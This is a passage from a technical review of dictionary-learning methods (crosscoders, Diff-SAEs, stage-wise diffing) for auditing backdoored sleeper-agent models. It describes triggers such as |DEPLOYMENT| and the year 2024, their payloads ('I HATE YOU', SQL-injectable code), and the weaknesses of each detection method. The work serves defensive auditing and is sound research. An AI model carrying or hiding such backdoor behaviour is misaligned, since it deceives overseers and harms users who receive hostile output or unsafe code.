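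A feature in $B$ has no decoder vector for the cleaned model, so that model's error has no effect on it and nothing pushes it towards being shared. An ordinary crosscoder pushes features strongly towards being shared. When the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the 500 ordinary features most biased towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, and the 500 most biased towards Qwen averaged 0.17. Even the most extreme features kept some decoder length in both models.

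The DFC also removes one of the ambiguities of the shared activation. If a feature in $B$ is active on |DEPLOYMENT|, the auditor knows that the backdoored model represented the string, because the feature's activation does not depend on the cleaned model's activations.

Every feature in $B$ has a decoder vector of zero for the cleaned model, whether or not that model still represents the concept, so a zero vector is no longer evidence that the concept is gone. The researcher also fixes the size of each group in advance. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, 5% of the 131,072 features belonged to each model, or 6,554 per model. A backdoor may need only a few of these features, and the rest will learn whatever else lowers the reconstruction error.

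The researchers used a toy model to study what the reserved entries learn. It had 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, with 51 exclusive to each of the two models being compared. They counted a concept as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The DFC recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than concepts, as is probably the case for real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC.

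The DFC also usually had more false positives. Some of its reserved features matched a shared concept, and others matched no concept. The researchers consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than flagging a spurious one. The tradeoff is worse for tracing a backdoor, because a shared concept in group $B$ looks like a feature that clean fine-tuning deleted.

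Nobody knows the true list of differences between real models, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's decoder vector. They then steered each model with its own version of the vector, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature scores 5 if its effect does not transfer at all. The DFC's exclusive features clustered at 5, while many of the ordinary crosscoder's exclusive features scored 1. Shared features scored about the same in both designs. The two designs also reconstructed activations equally well, each explaining 81.7% of the variance.

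The DFC also found features that the ordinary crosscoder missed. Both had a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese government's positions, but only the DFC had separate ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad, as well as a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, it found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which the researchers had not known to look for. Most of the features it marked as exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method for screening, followed by steering tests.

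With three random seeds, the broad Chinese-government feature appeared in every run, but the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese ones appeared in two. Some of the narrower features did not appear when the reserved group was smaller, at 1% or 3%. If a dictionary for the cleaned model lacks a backdoor feature, an auditor should therefore retrain the dictionary with other seeds before concluding anything.

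The most serious doubt, which directly affects backdoor research, comes from preliminary comparisons of a base model with its own fine-tuned version. The researchers found "mirror features", apparently the same kind of twins that Latent Decoupling produces, but did not investigate further. A backdoored model and its cleaned descendant differ in far fewer ways than Llama and Qwen do, so the reserved groups would have far fewer differences to represent, and twins would probably be common.

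### Adding a loss on the difference

The Delta-Crosscoder starts from an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder and changes the criteria for which features it learns. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations of the base and fine-tuned models, and let $\Delta = b - a$. The crosscoder predicts $\Delta$ as $(W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z$, where $z$ is the vector of feature activations and $W_{\text{base}}$ and $W_{\text{ft}}$ are the two models' decoders. Training works as follows.

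1. Set aside 20% of the dictionary as shared features and leave the other 80% to represent differences.
2. Give the two groups separate limits on active features, with a larger one for the shared group. In the main settings the base limit is 200 per token and the shared group's multiplier is 2.
3. Compute the difference loss from the non-shared features only, by setting the shared ones to zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \Delta - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_\Delta \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert_2^2$$

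4. Add this to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_s\,\text{sparsity}(z) + \lambda_\Delta\,\mathcal{L}_\Delta$$

With separate limits, a rare feature no longer competes with the common shared ones to be active. The DFC, as described, reserves dictionary entries but not places among the active features.

Setting the shared features to zero in step 3 prevents them from being used to reconstruct the difference. Otherwise, $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$ would equal the squared difference between the two models' reconstruction errors, and a crosscoder could lower it by making the same errors for both models.

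For the sleeper agent, the invented activations at the |DEPLOYMENT| token were (0, 1.2, 1.6) in the base model and (3, 5.2, 1.6) in the backdoored one, so $\Delta$ is (3, 4, 0). A crosscoder without a deployment feature has a reconstruction error of 9 + 16 = 25 in the backdoored model, and $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$ is also 25. The researchers set $\lambda_\Delta$ to 0.005, so the difference loss adds 0.125. If both losses are on the same scale, this raises the reward for learning the feature by only half a percent. The scales may differ, because the researchers report that with larger weights the difference loss dominated and reconstruction got worse. Still, much of the benefit probably comes from the separate limits and the training text. The paper's ablations, which remove the fine-tuning data and enlarge the dictionary, do not separate these effects from that of the difference loss.

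The training text is also new. The researchers sampled 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. They then ran every prompt and answer through both models. If the fine-tuned model brings up baking in an unrelated answer, the training text contains that effect of the fine-tuning. The generated answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest was web text, chats and, where available, the fine-tuning data.

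This step helps less with a backdoor, because the sleeper agent answers as the base model would unless the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|. Text generated without that trigger shows no trace of the payload. An auditor who knows the trigger can add it to some prompts, but one who doesn't has the same difficulty as the methods Petrowitsch and colleagues tested on ordinary text.

### What the Delta-Crosscoder found

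The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models with a known, deliberately planted quirk. None of the quirks depends on a trigger.

- Two Llama 3.2 models had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- One Gemma 2 9B model played a guessing game in which it had to hide the word "gold".
- One Qwen 2.5 7B model had picked up a liking for cats from training on number sequences.
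- Six models, three each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had become harmful in general after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

The paper lists the Llama 3.2 models as 8B, but their dictionary sizes fit the 1B version, as does the stated range of 1B to 9B parameters.

For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative decoder norms, steered the model with each one and read the text that activated it most. A method succeeded on an organism if at least one feature had a relevant effect and activated on relevant text. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms and a crosscoder with designated shared features on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with 400 active features per token. With 200, the paper reports four successes in one place and five in another.

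Some features controlled the models' behavior better than others. Adding the cake feature to the base model made it endorse an oven temperature of 450°F, which it otherwise rejected. In the misaligned models, one feature controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals. Adding the harmful-advice feature to the base model produced misaligned answers, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model suppressed them less reliably. The "gold" features never made the model output the word, although one activated on riddles about it. The cat feature had weak effects and made the base model express fondness for animals in general.

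The base model's response matters for tracing because a feature can look specific to the fine-tuned model even when the base model's later layers already respond to it. If steering a cleaned sleeper agent along the payload feature produces "I HATE YOU", the layers after the steered one still respond to that direction, but the cleaned model may never produce the direction itself.

A further comparison set the Delta-Crosscoder against the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary. For each organism, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 five activating examples and two steered answers from the Delta-Crosscoder and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. They scored its guesses from 1 to 5 and compared them with the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens. The two methods scored about the same on false facts and misalignment, and both scored perfectly on the hidden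 word. The Activation Difference Lens scored higher on the cat preference. Its published scores came from an agent that could question the model repeatedly, so the Delta-Crosscoder did well with less information. The protocols differ too much for a finer ranking.

To check for false alarms, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy of itself. The relative decoder norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed the steering test, so the method did not find false differences between identical models. Comparing the model with a harmless fine-tuned version, or a matched control, would have been a harder test and closer to what an auditor faces.

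The paper also reports training the method without the fine-tuning data, on one misaligned model and on the Kansas model. It recovered features with the same kinds of effect. This is encouraging for an auditor who lacks the attacker's data, but the test covers only two models, and both show the behaviour on ordinary prompts. The paper gives the most extreme relative norm in this test as 52.5, although the scale stops at 1. If the figure is a percentage, the feature scored 0.525, barely outside the range of the identical copies. In that case, an auditor should rank features by their norms instead of applying a cut-off such as 0.9, which would exclude the feature that steering confirms.

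A dictionary about six times as large, with roughly 114,000 features, split the one or two main features into about six related ones. A small dictionary is therefore easier to use for finding a change, while a larger one helps separate it into parts. However, some of the small dictionaries had many dead features. For the cat preference, 64% of the Delta-Crosscoder's features were dead, compared with 8% for the ordinary crosscoder with the lower limit.

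### Training on the difference alone

A Diff-SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder with a different input. The researcher runs the same tokens through both models, subtracts one activation from the other, and trains the dictionary on the result. In Kumar's version, the difference $\Delta a = a^{\text{ft}} - a^{\text{base}}$ takes the place of $a$ in the SAE's encoder and loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \Delta a - \widehat{\Delta a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

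Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes whatever the two models have in common before training starts, so a small change no longer competes with everything else the model represents. In the invented example, the question feature adds (0, 1.2, 1.6) to both activations, so it cancels and leaves a difference of (3, 4, 0). A single feature whose encoder weights and decoder vector are both (0.6, 0.8, 0) then has an activation of 5 and reconstructs that difference exactly.

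The subtraction also discards information that an auditor may need. A Diff-SAE has one decoder vector per feature, which leaves no decoder lengths to compare across models. A concept whose strength rises from 0 to 5 between the models produces the same difference as one that rises from 5 to 10, so a Diff-SAE cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become stronger.

If clean fine-tuning leaves the deployment feature unchanged, the backdoored and cleaned models' activations are equal along that direction, so a Diff-SAE trained on their difference won't learn the feature. An auditor who finds no deployment feature in the Diff-SAE therefore can't tell whether both models have it or neither does.

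Subtracting the base model instead avoids this problem. A Diff-SAE trained on the backdoored model minus the base model can be run, unchanged, on the cleaned model minus the base model. If clean fine-tuning kept the feature, its activation on |DEPLOYMENT| stays near 5. If the feature fell to a fifth of its strength, the difference is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the feature is gone, the activation is 0. This assumes that the feature has not rotated and that the clean data did not add an unrelated change along the same direction. Nobody seems to have tried this method on a backdoor.

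A repurposed feature should leave a recognisable pattern in the difference between the backdoored and cleaned models. Suppose the cleaned model uses the deployment direction on release notes instead of on |DEPLOYMENT|. The cleaned-minus-backdoored difference is then (−3, −4, 0) on triggered text and (3, 4, 0) on release notes. ReLU activations can't be negative, so the Diff-SAE needs two features with opposite decoder vectors, one for each kind of text. Such a pair, with a decoder cosine near −1, would be worth investigating.

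### The SQL-injection backdoor

Kumar's May 2026 study is the only direct test of these designs on a triggered backdoor. The year 2024 triggers the backdoor, which makes the model write database code open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input runs as a command. Kumar planted the backdoor in SmolLM2-360M once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, then trained a crosscoder and two sizes of Diff-SAE at four layers of each resulting model.

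The table gives his Backdoor Isolation Score for the best feature in each dictionary. This combined score cannot exceed 0.40 on his test prompts.

| Fine-tuning | Dictionary | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Crosscoder, 30,720 features | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| LoRA | Diff-SAE, 30,720 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| LoRA | Diff-SAE, 3,840 features | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.386 |
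| Full | Crosscoder, 30,720 features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Full | Diff-SAE, 30,720 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Full | Diff-SAE, 3,840 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Kumar concludes that a Diff-SAE is the much better tool for finding backdoors, and he attributes the gap to dilution. If the backdoor adds one fixed direction to the activations on triggered prompts, that direction may make up a tenth of the difference between the two models' activations but only a hundredth of their combined activations. These proportions are illustrative, not measured. He notes that Minder and colleagues had already found an advantage for difference-based SAEs in Gemma 2 2B.

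The crosscoder's scores are too low for dilution to be the whole explanation. If $t$ of a feature's 125 active prompts are among the 500 triggered ones, the harmonic mean of precision and recall is $2t/(125 + 500)$. A feature that ignores the trigger should have about a fifth of its active prompts triggered, so $t$ is 25 and the score is

$$\frac{2 \times 25}{625} \times (1 - 0.05) = 0.076$$

Each of the crosscoder's eight scores belongs to the best of 30,720 features. If all the features ignored the trigger and varied at random, the highest score would be roughly 0.13. Seven of the eight scores are below this. A score of 0.000 means that no feature in the dictionary exceeded its threshold on any triggered prompt.

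The detailed figures for layer 18 after LoRA support this. The best feature had a precision of 0.024, meaning that it was active on 125 prompts and only 3 of them contained the trigger. The reported false positive rate of 0.003 makes sense only if Kumar counted it on the 1,000 prompts with the year 2023, which gives 3 more. The other 119 active prompts had no year. So the crosscoder's features responded most strongly to prompts without a year, or were dead on these prompts. This suggests that the dictionary was poorly trained, although that is an inference from the scores. A properly trained crosscoder of this size should have some feature for a line that appears in a fifth of the prompts, whether or not the line triggers anything.

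The training set-up makes this explanation plausible. Kumar trained each dictionary on 250,000 tokens, or about eight per feature in the large ones, while the Delta-Crosscoder was trained on 200 million. His crosscoder also used an L1 penalty on activations with no term for decoder length. He acknowledges that the L1 penalty puts crosscoders at a disadvantage and that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

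The crosscoder's one better result, 0.235 at layer 26 after full fine-tuning, may also be less impressive than it looks, because the feature seems to respond to prompts that state a year, with a preference for 2024. Of the 125 prompts that activated it, 77 were triggered. By the same reasoning about false positives, 47 of the others had the year 2023 and only one had no year.

Chance could not produce the Diff-SAE's scores, but the dictionary may contribute little to them. If triggered prompts have the largest activation differences, many directions would rank them first, including untrained ones. The list of best features gives a hint of this. At layer 14 after full fine-tuning, the best of the 30,720 features was number 0, and at the other layers it was number 164, 297 or 676. Code that picks the best feature usually returns the first of several tied ones, so these low numbers suggest that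 dozens or hundreds of features reached the maximum. Kumar takes the variety of best features as a sign that the model encodes the backdoor redundantly. Ranking the prompts by the size of the difference, without a dictionary, would have been a useful baseline.

The score also uses the trigger labels to pick the feature, so a result of 0.40 shows that a suitable feature exists in the dictionary but is little evidence that an auditor who does not know the trigger would notice it among thousands of others. Kumar suggests that a monitor built on such a feature could raise no false alarms, but this would need testing on prompts that were not used to choose the feature. Moving the threshold to the top 20% of prompts would let a perfect feature score 1 on the same test.

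The evidence for the backdoor itself is thin, since Kumar checked it with only five completions per year. After LoRA, the model wrote unsafe code in all five completions for 2024 and two of five for 2023. If the year made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The result after full fine-tuning was much clearer. Kumar had no matched control, so some of the Diff-SAE's features may only detect the year line. He also used a single random seed and one small model.

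Activation differences carried a strong signal of this backdoor at every layer tested, but the study does not show how a well-trained crosscoder would have performed.

### Which design for which question

The choice of dictionary design depends mostly on which two models the auditor compares, because a design meant to isolate differences will find a surviving backdoor feature only if one of the models lacks it.

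| Question | Models | Design | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker's training add? | Base and backdoored | Diff-SAE first, then a Delta-Crosscoder | The text must contain the trigger, and a matched control may have the same features |
| Did part of the backdoor survive? | Base and cleaned | Delta-Crosscoder or Diff-SAE | A surviving string detector may do nothing |
| Which features might clean fine-tuning have deleted? | Backdoored and cleaned | DFC with several seeds | Zero vectors come from the design, so every candidate needs Latent Scaling |
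| How strong is a known backdoor feature after cleaning? | All three | BatchTopK crosscoder, or a Diff-SAE trained on backdoored minus base and run on cleaned minus base | Rotation can look like weakening |
| Did a feature move to new contexts? | Backdoored and cleaned | Diff-SAE | Look for pairs with opposite directions, and check each model separately |

A Diff-SAE is a sensible first step because it can be small. In Kumar's test, 3,840 features did almost as well as 30,720. But a Diff-SAE cannot replace a crosscoder in an audit of clean fine-tuning, because the audit may need to show that a feature was kept, and the crosscoder is the design that gives a kept feature an entry with a decoder vector in each model.

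The DFC could in principle be adapted to all three models at once. One reserved group would hold features that the backdoored and cleaned models share but the base model lacks, and another would hold features found only in the backdoored model. During training, a deployment feature would then fall into the first group if it survived clean fine-tuning and the second if it was deleted. The false positives in the toy model suggest that both groups would also contain many ordinary features, so a feature's group would only be a reason to test it.

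## Fine-tuning one dictionary in stages

A crosscoder learns its features from both models at once, whereas stage-wise model diffing starts with an SAE for the base model, keeps training it as the text and the model change, and measures how far each feature's decoder vector rotates in the process. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024) and tested it on the original sleeper agents. They call the results preliminary.

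### Four stages and two paths

The method needs two checkpoints of one model and two mixes of text. For the sleeper agent, the checkpoints are the model without and with the backdoor, and the second mix is the first plus some of the sleeper agent's training data. Each of the four pairings of checkpoint and mix is a stage.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base | Base mix |
| D (data first) | Base | Base mix plus sleeper data |
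| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Base mix |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Base mix plus sleeper data |

The researcher trains an SAE from scratch only at stage S. One copy of it then goes through fine-tuning at D and afterwards at F, and another copy goes through M and then F. The measurement uses the second step of each path. Let $d_i^{D}$ and $d_i^{M}$ be the decoder vectors of feature $i$ after the first step, and $d_i^{DF}$ and $d_i^{MF}$ its vectors after the second. The two cosines are

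$$x_i = \cos\left(d_i^{D},\ d_i^{DF}\right), \qquad y_i = \cos\left(d_i^{M},\ d_i^{MF}\right)$$

Only the model changes between D and F, so a low $x_i$ means the feature rotated when the sleeper agent replaced the base model. Between M and F only the text changes, so a low $y_i$ means the feature rotated when the sleeper data was introduced. A feature is a candidate if both values are low. Bricken and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.7, a rotation of about 46 degrees.

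Each stage has its own encoder and decoder. An auditor can therefore see how strongly a feature responds in each model, which a crosscoder's shared activation hides.

### Why the feature numbers stay aligned

The cosines are meaningful only if feature 812 at one stage corresponds to feature 812 at the next. Separately trained SAEs do not share a numbering, and many features in one have no close match in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in random seed and searched for the best one-to-one matching between their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a close counterpart in the other SAE.

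Fine-tuning the dictionary avoids the matching problem because every decoder vector starts from its old position and moves in small steps. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) bound how far the model's activations move during training. If the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, and a change in the weights moves the activations by at most $L$ times its own length, then one training step at learning rate $\eta$ moves an activation by at most $\eta L G$. On this basis, they trained an SAE for each checkpoint of a pretraining run, starting each one from the one before. The later SAEs could train in less than a twentieth of the steps. Since the bound grows with the number of steps, a short run of clean fine-tuning should be easier to track than pretraining.

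*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* tested the alignment directly on PaliGemma 2, a model that adds image input to Gemma 2 2B. For each of about 426,000 features, it compared the adapted decoder vector with the old vector with the same number and with the closest match anywhere in the old dictionary. About 96.4% of the features were unchanged, 3.4% changed direction but kept their number, and 0.2% were new. None had moved to another number.

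The same paper repeated the fine-tuning for eight layers with a different seed. Same-numbered features in the two runs had an average cosine of 0.93, and 84% of them were at 0.9 or above. Training noise alone therefore pushes about one feature in six below 0.9, so a cosine of 0.85 between two stages is weak evidence that the feature changed.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) instead trains a new SAE at every checkpoint, matches features by their activations, and counts unmatched features as births or deaths. This seems risky for tracing a backdoor. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features that fail to reappear across seeds mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text. A detector for |DEPLOYMENT| fits that description well, so matching could easily miss it.

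### Why one path is not enough

An invented example shows what each second step picks up.

| What the feature represents | $x$ (model changes) | $y$ (text changes) |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to write "I HATE YOU" after \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The word "HATE", common in the new text | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A terser tone that fine-tuning gave the model everywhere | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Python indentation | 0.98 | 0.98 |

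With the data-first path alone, the first and third features look alike, because both change direction when the model changes. With the model-first path alone, the first and second look alike, because both change direction when the text changes. Only the first feature depends on the model and the text together, as one expects of a backdoor feature, since the sleeper agent must have learned the backdoor and the text must show it.

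When Bricken and colleagues plotted both steps of a single path, the candidates still overlapped with features that had changed for only one of the two reasons. The candidates separated well only when the plot combined the second steps of both paths.

### What turned in the sleeper agents

For most experiments, Bricken and colleagues used a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and a dictionary of 256,000 features. Sleeper data made up 1% of the text. The "I HATE YOU" agent in this test writes its reasoning in a scratchpad before it answers.

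Only 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 on both axes. Of the two that stood out most, one is active on scratchpad text about |DEPLOYMENT| being missing and the model needing to be helpful, and the other on scratchpad text about the model being in deployment. A third feature in the same region was unrelated to the backdoor and responded to a mixture of things.

To judge the rest, the researchers gave Claude the 20 text fragments that activated each feature most and asked it to flag any feature related to the hateful phrase, the trigger, deception or deployment. They repeated the procedure with a second sleeper agent, which does not use a scratchpad and writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For a third test, they trained the second backdoor into a full-size Claude 3 Sonnet. For comparison, Claude also judged random samples of features, 500 in each of the first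 two tests.

| Model | Backdoor | Flagged among features that turned on both paths | Flagged at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | "I HATE YOU" | 12% of 169 | 4% |
| Smaller model | Unsafe code | 17% | 4% |
| Full-size Sonnet | Unsafe code | 8% | 4% |

Sleeper-related features are clearly more common among those that turned, but many of the matches could be due to chance. In the first row, 12% is about 20 features, and the random rate alone would produce about 7. Claude also probably flagged features too generously, since the random rate of 4% would mean more than 10,000 features across the whole dictionary, far more than this backdoor could require.

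Claude also missed some relevant features. In full-size Sonnet, the feature whose direction changed most responds to a stock instruction to complete a function. Claude saw only short fragments of text, most of which began after the line with the year, so it could not connect the instruction with the trigger. The researchers treat the share for malicious code as a lower bound.

The features that turned most were more informative than the overall percentages. In the smaller coding agent, the two outliers were a feature for code that extracts files to places it should not and a feature for the full stop that ends the line giving the year as 2024. The second is close to an ideal trigger detector. An auditor with limited time would do better to start with the features that turned most than to read every feature below 0.7.

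### Adding and removing the behaviour

A feature's direction may rotate without affecting the model's behavior, so Bricken and colleagues also tested what the features cause. They removed |DEPLOYMENT| from the prompt and steered the model by adding the direction of the feature for being in deployment to its activations. This one feature was enough to produce the payload without the trigger. When asked for help with some Python code, the model said that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did.

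Removing the payload was harder. When the researchers clamped the same feature to zero on prompts containing |DEPLOYMENT|, the model still wrote its hateful answer. They then also clamped the features with the most similar decoder directions, and the behaviour stopped somewhere between 10 and 200 clamped features. They tried only a few group sizes, so the smallest sufficient number is unknown.

In the example with 10 clamped features, the model still writes in its scratchpad that it sees the tag, but it then concludes that it should be helpful and writes ordinary code. Clamping apparently broke the link between the trigger and the payload but left the model able to detect the trigger.

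The asymmetry matters when tracking a single feature. If several neighbouring features carry the same instruction, clean fine-tuning could delete the one that steering picked out and leave a working backdoor. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding supports this concern, since features that differ from seed to seed can still reflect a small subspace that every seed recovers. An auditor should therefore track a feature together with its nearest neighbours. The evidence from the sleeper agent consists of a few sample conversations, with no success rates and no measure of what else the clamping damaged.

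### The same text without a sleeper agent

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the same mix of text, but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had no backdoor. In the corner of the plot where both cosines are low, Claude flagged 17% of the features as related to "I HATE YOU", compared with 3% of features chosen at random and 12% in the same corner for the real sleeper agent. This suggests that the method does not detect only backdoors.

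The features were different. Most responded to a single token, such as "HATE", and some also responded to unrelated text. They had rotated less and were closer to the other features. The researchers tried steering with many combinations of features and strengths, but none produced the sleeper agent's behaviour, because the pretrained model had never learned to connect the tag with the payload.

The share of relevant-looking features is no evidence that a model has a backdoor, because including the attacker's text in the data mix can produce such features by itself. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and rely on steering to filter out false positives. A matched control would have been a stricter baseline than the pretrained model.

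In the baseline, the researchers also found a feature very similar to the unrelated third one in the sleeper agent. Both runs started from the same dictionary, and the researchers suspect that some of its features were prone to rotate regardless of the fine-tuning data. Features that also rotate in a harmless comparison run can be ruled out as backdoor candidates.

Later work has added filters to this method. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) studied how a Llama model changed when it learned to process images. The study kept a feature only if it had turned, responded to images, became more active on questions about spatial relations, and stayed active when neutral questions replaced the spatial ones. The last condition removes features that react only to words such as "left". A backdoor auditor could require a feature to be active on triggered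 prompts before the first word of the payload, which would exclude most features that detect "HATE".

### How it compares with a crosscoder

On the sleeper agents, Bricken and colleagues found the stage-wise method more sensitive than the first version of Anthropic's crosscoder. The crosscoder found sleeper-agent features but failed to separate them from many unrelated features that also differed between the models. They gave no figures for this comparison and allowed that crosscoders might improve. The later crosscoder with designated shared features separated the sleeper-agent features much better, which suggests that much of the gap has closed.

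The stage-wise method also needs more information. It uses the split between old and new text to decide which features to flag, so it requires the fine-tuning data or something like it. An auditor who has the data but doesn't know the trigger can still run it, since nobody has to identify which examples matter. Without the data, the method loses one of its two axes. Unlike a crosscoder, it works only for two checkpoints of the same model.

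Both results may overstate how well the methods work, because the sleeper agents were trained so narrowly. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* reports that narrowly finetuned models show strong signs of their training even on unrelated text, and that mixing in ordinary chat data weakens those signs. A more realistic attack would probably leave a fainter change for either method to find.

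### A replication on a small model

An open replication from 2025 switched to TinyStories Instruct 33M, a model that writes simple children's stories. The researchers put |DEPLOYMENT| into half of the training examples and replaced the stories in those examples with repeated "I HATE YOU". Instead of SAEs, they used crosscoders with 3,072 features each that read five points in the residual stream of a single model. Training and analysis together take under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

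They counted a feature as relevant only if its five most activating tokens all came from the trigger or the payload. Of the active features with two low cosines, 71% met this condition in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Many of the others concerned words such as "Summary:" that structure the training examples.

The set-up probably explains much of the jump from 12% to 71%. Half of the training examples were poisoned, the dictionary was some 80 times smaller, and the model's knowledge covers little besides stories. The relevance condition also favours single-token features, which Anthropic's baseline produced without any backdoor. The replication confirms that the procedure works on another model and kind of dictionary, but it includes neither a baseline without a backdoor nor a steering test.

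The replication's most useful contribution is a warning that the two paths end with different dictionaries for the same model and text, so a feature with the same number may mean different things in each. Some features were about the backdoor in only one final dictionary, and these generally did not appear among the candidates. A large turn on one axis predicted relevance mainly in the final dictionary of the corresponding path. Bricken and colleagues do not say which of the two dictionaries they read their features from. The replication also kept the sparsity penalty constant during fine-tuning, because changing it would make features turn for reasons unrelated to the model.

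### A proposal for clean fine-tuning

What follows is a proposal, since no published study seems to have applied the four stages to clean fine-tuning.

The obvious translation treats the clean fine-tuning data as the new text, and it would fail. The gradient of the squared reconstruction error with respect to a decoder vector is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d_i}\,\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 = -2 f_i\,(a - \hat a)$$

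so a feature that is inactive on every token does not move at all. Clean data never contains |DEPLOYMENT|. The deployment feature would end with a cosine of 1 whether clean fine-tuning had kept it or deleted it. The new text should therefore still be the triggered text, and only the pair of models should change.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Backdoored | General text and clean fine-tuning data |
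| D | Backdoored | The same, plus 1% triggered prompts with both kinds of answer |
| M | Cleaned | As in S |
| F | Cleaned | As in D |

The step from S to D matters more here than in the original. The features that rotate in this step are those needed to represent triggered text in the backdoored model, and they form the list to follow. The step from D to F shows how cleaning affected each one. The step from M to F shows which features are still needed to represent triggered text in the cleaned model.

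Cosines alone cannot show whether the cleaned model still represents the trigger after the D-to-F step. Planting a backdoor rotates features' decoder vectors, but deleting one may only stop the features from activating. Suppose the deployment feature has an activation of 5 on |DEPLOYMENT| in the backdoored model. If the cleaned model no longer represents the string, the activation drops to 0 when training at F begins, so the decoder vector gets no gradient and stays where it was. The vector also stays where it was if the cleaned model represents the string exactly as before. The auditor therefore has to record the feature's activation on triggered prompts at both stages, as well as its cosine.

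Several other things could mislead the auditor:

- Some training recipes revive inactive features by giving them new work. A deleted deployment feature might then turn and respond to release notes, as if the model had repurposed it, when only the dictionary had. Switching off the revival during fine-tuning avoids this.
- A dictionary trained at S without triggers has no feature for |DEPLOYMENT|, so the two paths may assign the string to different numbers. The auditor should search both final dictionaries for it by direction and by activating text.
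- Directions can drift without any change in meaning. Xu and colleagues found that features kept turning during pretraining after their meaning had settled, and a general drift of the cleaned model's activations would turn many features at once. A low cosine counts for more if most other features stayed near 1.
- Clean fine-tuning probably changes the model less than planting the backdoor did, so few features may fall below 0.7. It is safer to rank the features, and to compare the ranking with the spread between two runs that differ only in their seed.
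- Some of the features that turn may only detect the string, so the matched control and its cleaned version should go through the same four stages.

An auditor who also has the base model could train one SAE on it, fine-tune that SAE on the backdoored model, and then fine-tune it again on the cleaned model, much as Xu and colleagues did with pretraining checkpoints. All three stages would use the same mix of text, with 1% triggered prompts. This gives up the two-path control, but a deployment feature that already has a number in the first dictionary should keep it through all three models, with a separate activation in each.

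## Deciding whether a backdoor feature was deleted, kept or repurposed

No published study seems to have followed a backdoor's features through all three models. The procedure below therefore combines steps that researchers have tested separately, for example on uncleaned backdoored models and on models that had unlearned dangerous knowledge. Nobody has tested the whole procedure.

1. Find the features that the attacker's training planted or changed, by comparing the base and backdoored models.
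2. Compare each feature's decoder norm and direction in the three models.
3. If the cleaned model's decoder vector is short, test for a remainder that the dictionary missed.
4. Measure the feature in each model separately, on triggered and on ordinary prompts.
5. Steer and clamp the feature in the cleaned model, and steer the base model in the same way for comparison.

Steps 2 to 4 show whether the trigger still activates the feature, and step 5 shows whether the feature still causes the behaviour. An auditor should record the two results separately, because clean fine-tuning can change one without changing the other. The results can combine in four ways for a sleeper agent that no longer writes "I HATE YOU".

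| Does \|DEPLOYMENT\| still activate the feature? | Does the feature still cause the payload? | Likely effect of clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It left this feature alone and suppressed the payload somewhere else |
| Yes | No | It kept the feature but cut its connection to the payload |
| No | Yes | It cut the connection between the string and the feature, and the later layers could still produce the payload |
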